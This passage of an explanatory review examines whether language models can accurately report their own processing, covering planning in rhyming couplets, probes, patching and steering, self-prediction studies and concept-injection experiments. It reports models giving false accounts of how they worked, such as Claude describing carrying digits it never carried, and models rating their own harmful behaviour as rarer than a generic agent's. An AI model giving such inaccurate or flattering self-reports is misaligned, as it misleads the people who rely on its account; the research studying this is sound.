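This is good evidence that the models can't reliably access their temperature, but the test could easily miss a small advantage. A judge who always answers HIGH for crazy sentences and LOW for factual ones will be right about half the time if each type comes equally often from high and low temperatures. Two thirds of the prompts were of these types, so scores close to chance were likely. The models also differed from the one in the original case, Gemini 1.0, which was no longer available. Comșa and Shanahan had picked it because its writing changed more with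 temperature than Gemini 1.5's did.

The results also create a problem for the causal definition, since a verdict that is right only half the time isn't an accurate description. Comșa and Shanahan could reply that they claimed only that a correct verdict reached this way would meet the definition, not that the method was reliable.

The rest of the dispute is about what the word should mean, and the better definition depends on what the reader wants to know. Comșa and Shanahan give the example of a model that answers a question several times, measures how similar its answers are, and reports low confidence when they differ. An outsider could do the same, but the report would still be useful. If Anna wants to know whether her letter sounds blunt, she can ask the model that wrote it or another one. Asking why the letter opens with the fault is different, because the answer concerns how it was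 written. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) distinguishes reports that may depend on internal states hidden from observers from those that may depend on "general inference from public evidence". Another model can use public evidence alone to suggest a plausible reason for the opening. The explanation from the model that wrote the letter is worth more only if that model has some privileged access to its own internal states.

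### A sum with visible working

Neither elephant case came with a record of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues had a partial record of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. The model used parallel paths but then described carrying the 1. When the researchers traced the sum again within that conversation, they found the same features active as when the model was given the sum alone, so it had not switched to the schoolbook method.

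Claude's account was partly right, because the path that found the last digit did use a memorized fact about numbers ending in 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to the addition table that many people know by heart. But the account also described carrying a 1 and adding a column of tens, when the model had instead used a rough estimate of the total.

Claude also uses the same memorized fact in ordinary text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the fact helped Claude predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the fact for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. People probably seldom explain how to work out a journal's year from its volume number, so Claude would have no standard explanation to imitate if asked how it got 1995.

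A model can also explain its mistakes fluently without being good at the task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify the teenager's answer and explained themselves after learning the correct one. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. In 68 of 114 sessions it used a word such as "stereotype", often to admit that it had taken enthusiasm for sport or a slip in grammar as a sign of youth. In separate sessions, it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. Six models are too few to show that self-criticism generally goes with poor judgment, but this result is a reason not to treat a candid tone as evidence of self-knowledge.

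### How people explain their choices

People misreport the causes of their behavior too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares models' explanations with those of patients with certain brain lesions, who give false reasons for what they did and sincerely believe them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports similar errors in healthy people. In one study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

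In another of their studies, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, but 86 percent of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging which cause is plausible. Someone asked why they enjoyed a party thinks of why people generally enjoy parties and checks that nothing obvious contradicts that explanation. The answer will often be right, because the usual cause is often the real one. The remark about busy landlords in Anna's reply could have come about the same way.

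To test this idea, Nisbett and a colleague had women read a job application in which details varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers rated the applicant and estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the application estimated the same effects from brief descriptions of the details. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the real effects. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.94 and the observers' at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did no better or worse.

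Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is not evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Song and colleagues set nearly the same standard for models 48 years later.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also allow that people might do better if someone interrupted them during the process or trained them to pay attention to it.

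### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that many of these studies asked for information that people had never held in memory. Someone who took more electric shocks than average, for example, can't remember why they differed from people they never compared themselves with. In their theory, people can report what they are paying attention to because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud during a task puts that information into words as it comes up. Later, much of it has faded, and a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" encourages people to fill the gaps by inference.

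Thinking aloud has a good record in the experiments reviewed. In one card-sorting study, people placed the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Recall after a task can also be informative if the question is specific and asked immediately. But skills that have become automatic leave little in short-term memory to report, and asking people for reasons they would not otherwise have considered can change how they do the task.

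In *Writing as Problem Solving*, Hayes and Flower (1980) used the method to study writers. Each writer sat in a quiet office with a tape recorder, opened an envelope naming a topic and an audience, and spoke their thoughts for about an hour while writing. Hayes and Flower then compared the transcript with the notes and the finished essay. One writer, assigned an article on abortion for a Catholic weekly, began by saying, "How am I going to handle this?"

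The transcripts are much less orderly than Gemini's six steps. Writers broke off mid-sentence to correct a word, and new ideas interrupted their planning. Some polished each sentence before starting the next, others planned the whole essay first, and some never reviewed their work. Gemini listed revision last, after the brainstorming and the rhyme scheme, as a textbook might. A human poet might well give an equally tidy account from memory, so tidiness alone doesn't show that Gemini's account was invented.

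### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Models and people can both give a plausible cause for what they did in place of the real one, and an outside observer is a good check on either. A model's chain of thought also resembles thinking aloud, since it appears during the work. But a writer who mutters "that's the wrong word" would probably have changed the word without saying anything, whereas a model's written reasoning can change the work as well as describe it.

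Ericsson and Simon blame many poor accounts on people's forgetting, but a model answering Anna's question still has the whole letter in its input. The letter doesn't show why the model chose those words or which others it nearly chose. The model's hidden states might hold some of that information, and researchers have begun to test whether models can report such states, for instance by injecting a concept into them.

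A model can also explain a text it did not write. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any language model could receive another model's conversation and continue it as its own. If Anna copied the exchange to a different model and asked why it had opened with the fault, it would probably give her a reason, whereas most people would object that they hadn't written the letter. To limit this problem, Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini write the text and the account of it in a single reply.

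A language model's mistakes about what it did can also be more basic than the ones people make. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about themselves that observers don't, including their sensations, their plans and what they are attending to. The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred one pair of stockings, but they had looked at the stockings, whereas Gemini described readings aloud that never took place.

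In one respect, though, models are easier to study than people. A shopper can't choose between the same stockings again without remembering the first time, so Nisbett and Wilson could measure the effect of position on a group but not on one person's choice. Anna can resend her prompt as often as she likes. She could replace her landlord in the prompt with a retired neighbor who has plenty of time to read, then count how many of the new letters still open with the fault.

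## Do models plan a text ahead, and can they report the plan?

Suppose Anna asks the model how it came to request a plumber in her letter, and it replies, "I planned from the start to ask for a repair by the end of next week." The letter can't confirm this, but the model's hidden states might. If they already contained that request before the model wrote its first word, the model had a plan, and researchers can compare the report with it. If they didn't, the report is a reconstruction, even if it fits the letter well.

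Anna's prompt also made the model write out a list of steps, which is another kind of plan. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls a plan explicit if it is part of the output and implicit if it exists only in the hidden states. Other researchers call the implicit kind latent planning. Maar and colleagues split implicit planning into two stages. In forward planning, the hidden states at an early point represent a word that will come later. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned word.

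### Predicting a reply from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked for plans with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's hidden states. For many prompts, they recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, let the model write its reply, and labelled the reply with some feature, such as its length. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the hidden states alone. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the hidden states contain some information about the reply before the model has written any of it.

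They tested six features, each on two sets of prompts.

| Feature of the reply | Sets of prompts | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps in a mathematics solution | GSM8K, MATH | Number of steps |
| Animal introduced into a story | TinyStories, ROCStories | One of four animals |
| Answer given after a short explanation | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | One of the answer options |
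| Correctness of an exam answer | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | Right or wrong |
| Agreement with a factual statement | CREAK, FEVER | Whether the model's stance fits the facts |

The main tests used Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each came in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the true ones for the tuned models, and more weakly but still positively for the base models. On the other four features, the probes did clearly better than guessing for both versions. They also kept some of their accuracy when Dong and colleagues trained them on one set of prompts and tested them on the other, so they had learned more than the quirks of one set. In further tests on length and animals with models of up to 72 billion parameters,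 the probes predicted better for the larger models in each family.

The animal task comes closest to creative writing, but the story is only two sentences long. The prompt supplied the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. To a story about a car named Dependable, one model added "a chatty parrot". Dong and colleagues kept only each model's four most common animals. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3 in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, and their probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25.

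Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at points along the reply, stopping just before the animal's name. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Accuracy followed the same pattern when the probes predicted whether an answer to a medical exam question would be correct. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on the next few words, and returns to a clearer plan as the text builds up.

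The final rise doesn't require a plan. If the sentence has already mentioned a branch and a song, any reader could guess that a bird is likely. The dip is ambiguous too. A transformer can access the prompt's hidden states at any later token without copying their information into each new one, so a probe in the middle of the sentence could miss a plan that was still available. The probes were also trained partly on half-written replies, cut off shortly before the revealing word.

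### Asking the model for the same number

If the hidden states contain information about the length of the reply, a model might be able to report it. Dong and colleagues told the tuned models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens before answering. They gave the base models a few examples with the correct lengths filled in. They then compared the estimates with the lengths of replies the same models had written earlier, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank things in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

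The base models' estimates had a correlation close to zero. Most of the tuned models did only slightly better, and every model did far worse than the probes. Dong and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain more information about the coming reply than the models can report.

The comparison gives the probes an advantage, though, because they had trained on many labelled replies from the same model, while the tuned models had no examples. The estimates also came from a separate run with a different prompt, and asking for an estimate may itself change the length of the answer. But the unfamiliar unit doesn't explain the models' scores, because a model that always guessed half the true number of tokens would still have put the replies in the right order and scored 1.

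Another possible reason for the bad estimates is that language models judge length poorly even when the text is in front of them. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, had three small models write 1,000 summaries of US government reports, with targets between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked how long it was. The error grew with the length of the summary. When a program inserted a running count after each sentence, Qwen3-8B's average distance from its target length fell from 61 words to 21. A model might therefore have access to a plan for a long reply and still misjudge how long the reply will be. Dong and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish this failure from a lack of access.

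### How much of the prediction is a plan?

One can predict a lot about a reply from its prompt, without knowing anything about the model. For example, a question in four parts will get a longer answer than a question about the capital of France. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) measured how much a probe adds to such common-sense predictions. They used the simplest type of probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden states, so that the probe could do little computation of its own. They tested it on three models with seven or eight billion parameters and compared it with a predictor that always guesses the median length.

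At the end of the prompt, the probe's error on ordinary-language tasks was between 57 and 88 percent of the median guess's error. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, Merzouk and colleagues made a closer comparison:

| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Median length every time | 58.7 |
| Length and wording of the prompt | 50.5 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 42.3 |

The length and wording of the prompt thus account for half of the probe's advantage. The other half comes from something that word counts don't capture, but this could be the difficulty of the problem rather than a decision about how much to write. No predictor that uses only the prompt could do much better than the probe, because when the model answered the same problem ten times, its replies differed from the typical length by about 35 tokens.

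The estimate also changes as the model writes. Merzouk and colleagues compared a probe that read the hidden states at every token with a countdown from the first estimate. The probe was more accurate by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the later states contained information that the state at the end of the prompt did not. In Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction. The probe may simply have learned that much text follows that word. A report that accurately described the plan before the first token could therefore be out of date a few sentences later.

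Merzouk and colleagues don't call their finding a "plan" because their probes don't show that the model uses the estimate. Hanna and Ameisen raise the same objection, using the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, but the model only has to add two each time. They count something as planning only if the hidden states contain a representation that causes the model to write both the later word and the words that lead up to it. To show that, an experimenter has to change the representation and see what happens to the text.

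### Changing the hidden states

Researchers change a model's hidden states in two main ways. In patching, they replace a hidden state with one from a run on a different prompt. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the state to push it in a chosen direction.

Hanna and Ameisen used patching on the animal stories. They took two prompts that had led to different animals and replaced every hidden state at the last token of the first prompt with the corresponding state from the second. If those states determined the animal, the first story should now contain the second story's animal. This happened in fewer than 10 percent of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal did not change, even though a probe can predict the animal fairly well at that token.

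The experiment patched only the last token and left the hidden states for the story's first sentence unchanged. If that sentence mentions a pond, the model can use it again when it reaches the animal, and write "duck" whatever the last token's state contains. The result therefore rules out only the last token as the place where the model chose the animal, and it may still have chosen the duck elsewhere in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen think this is unlikely because the words before the animal tend to be generic. In one of their examples, a "small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and that description would fit many other animals.

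Length responds better to intervention. Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along the direction their probe had learned while the model solved mathematics problems. The average solution length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the strength and sign of the steering, compared with 227 without it. They did not test random directions for comparison or check whether the solutions were still correct. Even with those checks, the experiment would show that the direction can control length, but not that the model uses it without steering.

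### The rabbit at the end of the line

The best-known evidence for planning comes from a rhyming couplet. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a word that both rhymed and made sense.

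The map of influences led back to the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", two words that could end the second line. The "rabbit" features then influenced both the final word and the word "like", which helps set up the comparison with a rabbit.

The researchers tested this map on the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the middle to suit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, even where the word had nothing to do with the poem, and the line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote about the peaceful night. With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with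 "rabbit", it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit. In the carrot poem, injecting "green" at any token other than the line break had no effect on the ending.

This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. A representation of the final word existed before the model wrote the line, and changing it changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. The evidence still has limits. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their readable stand-in for the model missed some features. An injected word is also stronger and stranger than anything the model would produce by itself. Finally, the plan covers only one line of about eight words.

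### Planning in open models

Claude's internals are not public, so other groups turned to models that anyone can download. Maar and colleagues tested 23 of them, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a simple form of steering. They collected first lines that ended in each of ten rhymes, such as "-ain" and "-ick", and averaged the hidden states at the end of the line for each rhyme. The steering vector from one rhyme to another is the difference between the averages, slightly enlarged:

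v = 1.5 × (average state for "-ain" − average state for "-ick")

They added this vector at a single token at the end of the first line and let the model write the second. In nearly all the models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one. The middle of the line often changed too. After a first line that ended in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

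Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line prepares its ending by removing the first line of the poem and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match, so if it still produces a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, the remaining words must point towards it. All the models did this. A topic shared by the two lines is unlikely to explain the result, even though a poem about weather will tend to end in "rain" with or without a plan. The steered lines led to the new rhyme about as reliably as the ordinary lines led to the old one, although the first line of the poem had not changed.

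Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets when they traced the internal features that led to each rhyme in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, the second line usually begins with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that represent "near the end of a line of poetry" become active, and the model retrieves the sound it has to match from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme in about 40 percent of couplets, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent. The features therefore influence the last word, which is forward planning. The words in between often changed too, but they did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had, so Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models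 plan couplets forward but not backward.

The two groups also measured backward planning differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, and the steering may have been strong enough to produce the new rhyme after almost any line. Maar and colleagues removed the rhyme and counted any result above chance, so their test could detect slight preparation that Hanna and Ameisen's would miss. Maar and colleagues also chose the layer and token where steering worked best for each model. The results are compatible if the open models prepare for a rhyme slightly and Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares more strongly.

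Hanna and Ameisen did find backward planning over a distance of two words. They had models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To write "an", the model must already represent the noun in some form. The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it, and its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Suppressing those features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in models that had wrongly written "a".

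Hanna and Ameisen used a similar test to address the objection that "an accountant" is just one long word to the model. In this test, the model completes "Now there" after some dogs have left. The larger models wrote "is 1 dog", which is hard to see as a single unit. Small models often wrote "are" and then the correct number, "1". They could do the subtraction but had not used the result in time to choose the verb.

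Maar and colleagues found a similar result with questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart". Steering towards the other noun shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models, including the smallest. This is consistent with the failures of the small Qwen-3 models, because a model can be influenced by the coming noun and still write the wrong article most of the time. Both groups found that planning gets stronger with model size.

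### Where a plan can be read and where the model uses it

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applies both probes and patching to the same couplets and shows how far the two methods can disagree. It tests 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe on the first word of the new line. From the probes alone, one would conclude that all three models plan their rhyme at the line break, as Claude does.

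Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden states at the line break with states from a poem that had a different rhyme. They did the same at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the second line used the other poem's rhyme when they replaced the states in every layer at once.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
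| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B makes much use of the information at the line break. The other models look back at the rhyme word itself when they need it. The rhyme is probably still readable at the line break because these models also attend to the line's last word at that point, which leaves a trace that nothing later depends on. Each figure comes from only five pairs of poems, so the exact percentages could easily shift, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is too wide to be due to chance. Maar and colleagues used steering and similarly found that the line break clearly mattered only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

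The finding also weakens some of the evidence for forward planning. Changing the hidden state at the word "fright" is much like changing the word itself. If the model then rhymes with "fear", it is rhyming with the word it was given and need not have picked an ending in advance. For most of the 23 models, steering worked only at that word. In those models, the stronger evidence for a plan is that the middle of the line leads towards the rhyme.

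### How far "I first planned it" could be true

Rhymes and the choice between "a" and "an" are good test cases because they force a later word to affect earlier ones, which seldom happens in letters and essays. Ma and Rui ran their probes on ordinary text as a control and found that they predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies alone did. A writer's plan is usually looser than a choice of exact words. A model could have decided to ask for a plumber without having chosen the word "plumber", and Dong and colleagues' results show that some broad features of a reply can be detected before it begins. But none of these experiments has shown a model planning the content of a later sentence and writing towards it. The models were also fairly small, and planning increased with size, so leading models may well plan further ahead.

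A claim of planning is therefore more or less believable depending on the plan it describes. "I had the rhyme before I wrote the line" may be true of Claude 3.5 Haiku in some poems. "I knew roughly how long the letter would be" could be true, in a weak sense, of many models. "I planned from the start to ask for a repair by the end of next week" goes beyond the evidence. Anna's prompt already asked for a repair, so the model didn't need to plan that part, and it could have generated the date only when it reached the end of the sentence.

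Even when a model did plan ahead, its report may not be based on that plan. If someone asked Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B how they had written a couplet, both might well answer that they chose the rhyme first, because that is how people describe writing verse. The answer would be more accurate for Gemma-3-27B than for Qwen3-32B, but not because Gemma had any insight into its own process. Claude planned ahead to the rhyme "rabbit", yet when asked how it had added two numbers, it described the schoolbook method rather than the one it had used.

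In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested a longer version of the secret-number game, in which the model hosts Hangman and must keep a word secret. Partway through, they split the conversation into copies. In one copy they asked for the word, and in the others they asked about candidate words that fitted the letters revealed so far. A host with a fixed word would confirm only that word, but ordinary chat models failed to do this reliably, whatever their size. Even if a reasoning model picks a word in its chain of thought, standard chat systems delete that text after each turn, so the model no longer has access to it at the next guess.

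A plan in the hidden states, by contrast, is recomputed when the model rereads the poem to answer a question about it. The states at each point depend only on the text up to that point, so any "rabbit" features at the line break appear again and are available to the model when it answers. It is hard to tell whether the model uses them, because it can also read the word "rabbit" at the end of the finished line.

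An experimenter could test whether a model's report comes from its plan or from the written text by making the two disagree. The experimenter could plant "green" as the planned word at the line break, type in a second line that ends in "rabbit", and then ask the model which word it had planned. An answer of "rabbit" would suggest that the model was relying on the text. If it answered "green" much more often than it did without the planted word, the plan would have influenced the report.

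## Do models have any access to their own processing?

Anna has reason to trust the model's account of its writing over an outsider's only if the model has privileged access to its own processing. The temperature experiments found no sign of such access. But temperature is a hard case, because the setting takes effect only after the model has computed its scores. Other experiments test models on things they do compute, such as what they would reply to a prompt, which concept is active in their hidden states, or how much weight they give to ceiling height when comparing two apartments.

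### Predicting its own replies

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model that has studied the same behavior. The test has five steps:

1. Give the model a short prompt, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and record its reply. Suppose it writes "Fuji".
2. Turn the prompt into a question about the reply, such as what its second character would be. The correct answer is "u".
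3. Train the model on 30,000 questions of this kind, with answers that come from its own behavior.
4. Train a second model on the same questions and answers about the first model.
5. Ask both models to predict the first model's replies to new sorts of prompts.

If the first model relied only on its training examples, it should do no better than the second, which had the same examples. Neither model could use a chain of thought, so the first could not write out "Fuji" and read off the second letter. Any information about its reply that was not in the examples had to come from its internal computation.

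Before this training, GPT-4o answered 32.6 percent of the questions about itself correctly, roughly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Afterwards, each model predicted its own replies better than the other model did. GPT-4o answered 49.4 percent of the questions about itself correctly, while Llama 3.1 70B predicted GPT-4o's replies with 36.6 percent accuracy. Llama predicted its own replies with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, reached only 31.8 percent when predicting Llama's. Even with extra examples, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

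Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new questions about itself. On prompts where its replies had changed, it predicted the new reply in 35.4 percent of cases and the old one in 21.7 percent. A model that had only memorized facts about itself would have kept predicting the old replies. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself by computing the reply it would give, without writing it, and then working out the second letter or some other property of that reply.

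This worked only for very short replies. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, whether a movie review they would write would be positive, or how long a reply would be. These are among the simplest questions about a piece of writing. Self-simulation would explain the failures, because a model can compute one word of a reply in a single step but not a whole story. The failure to predict length also fits the finding that models estimate the length of their replies much less accurately than probes do.

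The advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether being asked something like "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer, a question that comes close to asking for reasons. Llama was right in 74.5 percent of cases, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, in 76.5 percent.

### Self-knowledge or similarity?

A model could be better at predicting its own behavior simply because it resembles itself more than any other model does. GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two were trained on different data and behave differently, and a model more like Llama might predict it as well as Llama does. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore included nearly identical models. Some were versions of the open model OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

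They tested 21 open models, without any special training, on pairs of sentences in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical. For each pair they measured the model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a sentence. The result is positive if the model is more likely to write S₁. For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and recorded how strongly it leaned towards one answer. A model that can introspect should give answers that match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model.

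The models usually picked the grammatical sentence, whether judged by their answers or by the probabilities they assigned, but the two measures agreed only weakly. On the 294 sentence pairs that divided the models, a model's answers matched a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well as its own. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and there was no further improvement when the two were the same model. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, also found no privileged access.

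If Anna asks her model why it wrote "Could you please" and the answer is that the phrase sounded more natural than "Please", that answer is a claim about the model's own preferences between two strings of words. On this evidence, the claim probably comes from general knowledge of English, which another model could supply equally well.

Song and colleagues used untrained models and a different task, so their result does not overturn the one from *Looking Inward*, but it does show that a fair test must compare a model with a very similar outsider. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behavior. Both improved, but neither judged claims about itself better than the other model did after the same training. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped outsiders predict its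 behavior more than explanations by other models did, even when the other models were stronger. Some models might have gained this advantage by reading their own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one by default, also had it. The comparison explanations all came from other model families, however, so similarity could still account for the difference.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model describes itself any better than it describes AI systems in general. They measured nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine sets of tests. One set recorded how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and others covered bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. The models then predicted these rates.

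| Source of the prediction | What it had to go on | Correlation with the model's real behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

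Asking models about "you" rather than a generic agent added nothing useful and made the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behavior at about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. The largest models predicted the behavior of AI systems somewhat better than small ones, but were no better at saying how their own behavior differed from that of other models. Some of the tests left little room for self-knowledge because all the models behaved alike, but self-reports also failed to capture the differences on tests where the models' behavior varied a great deal.

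### Planting a concept in the hidden states

All these tests compare what a model says with what it does. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic took a more direct approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changing the model's hidden states and asking whether it noticed. Lindsey set four conditions for introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy:** the model's description of its state is true.
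- **Grounding:** the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the model does not work out its state by reading its own output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has registered something about the state before it puts it into words.

The last condition excludes cases where the model's report is true and has the right cause, but the model recognised nothing until the word came out. For example, an experimenter stimulates the model in a way that makes it say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins its answer in the ordinary way, with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then produces "love". To make such cases less likely, Lindsey asked a yes-or-no question first.

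To make a vector representing a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one and what it was about, while adding the vector to its hidden states. A trial counted as a success only if the model first reported the injection and then named the concept.

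Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection layer and strength, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the Claude models tested. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting.

Failures were more common than successes. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made it talk about the concept without recognising that anything was odd. Even in successful trials, the model added details that nobody could check, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey warns that it may have made them up.

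An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and the injections did not make yes answers more common. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models, injections can push the answer towards yes on such questions, for example whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

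### Noticing that something is wrong

Other groups have repeated the experiment in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and injected the concept only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9 percent of injections and Llama 31.7 percent, counting only coherent answers. Even at its best, each model named the right concept in fewer than 14 percent of cases.

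Qwen named a specific but incorrect concept 4,733 times, and in 74.8 percent of those cases it said "apple". That was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly read the planted concept, we would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept had been planted. Correct answers also became much rarer when the injection stopped before the model began its reply. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is, and that continuing the injection during the reply makes the right word more likely. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who notice a reaction in themselves and supply a plausible cause for it.

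The results of these experiments also depend heavily on the question. With one setting that produced many correct detections, Qwen also said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so some effect remained, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection.

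*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Some features respond to a disturbance in the hidden states and suppress other features that would otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The base model, not yet trained as an assistant, answered yes in about 40 percent of trials whether or not there was an injection, so the ability to tell the difference came from later training.

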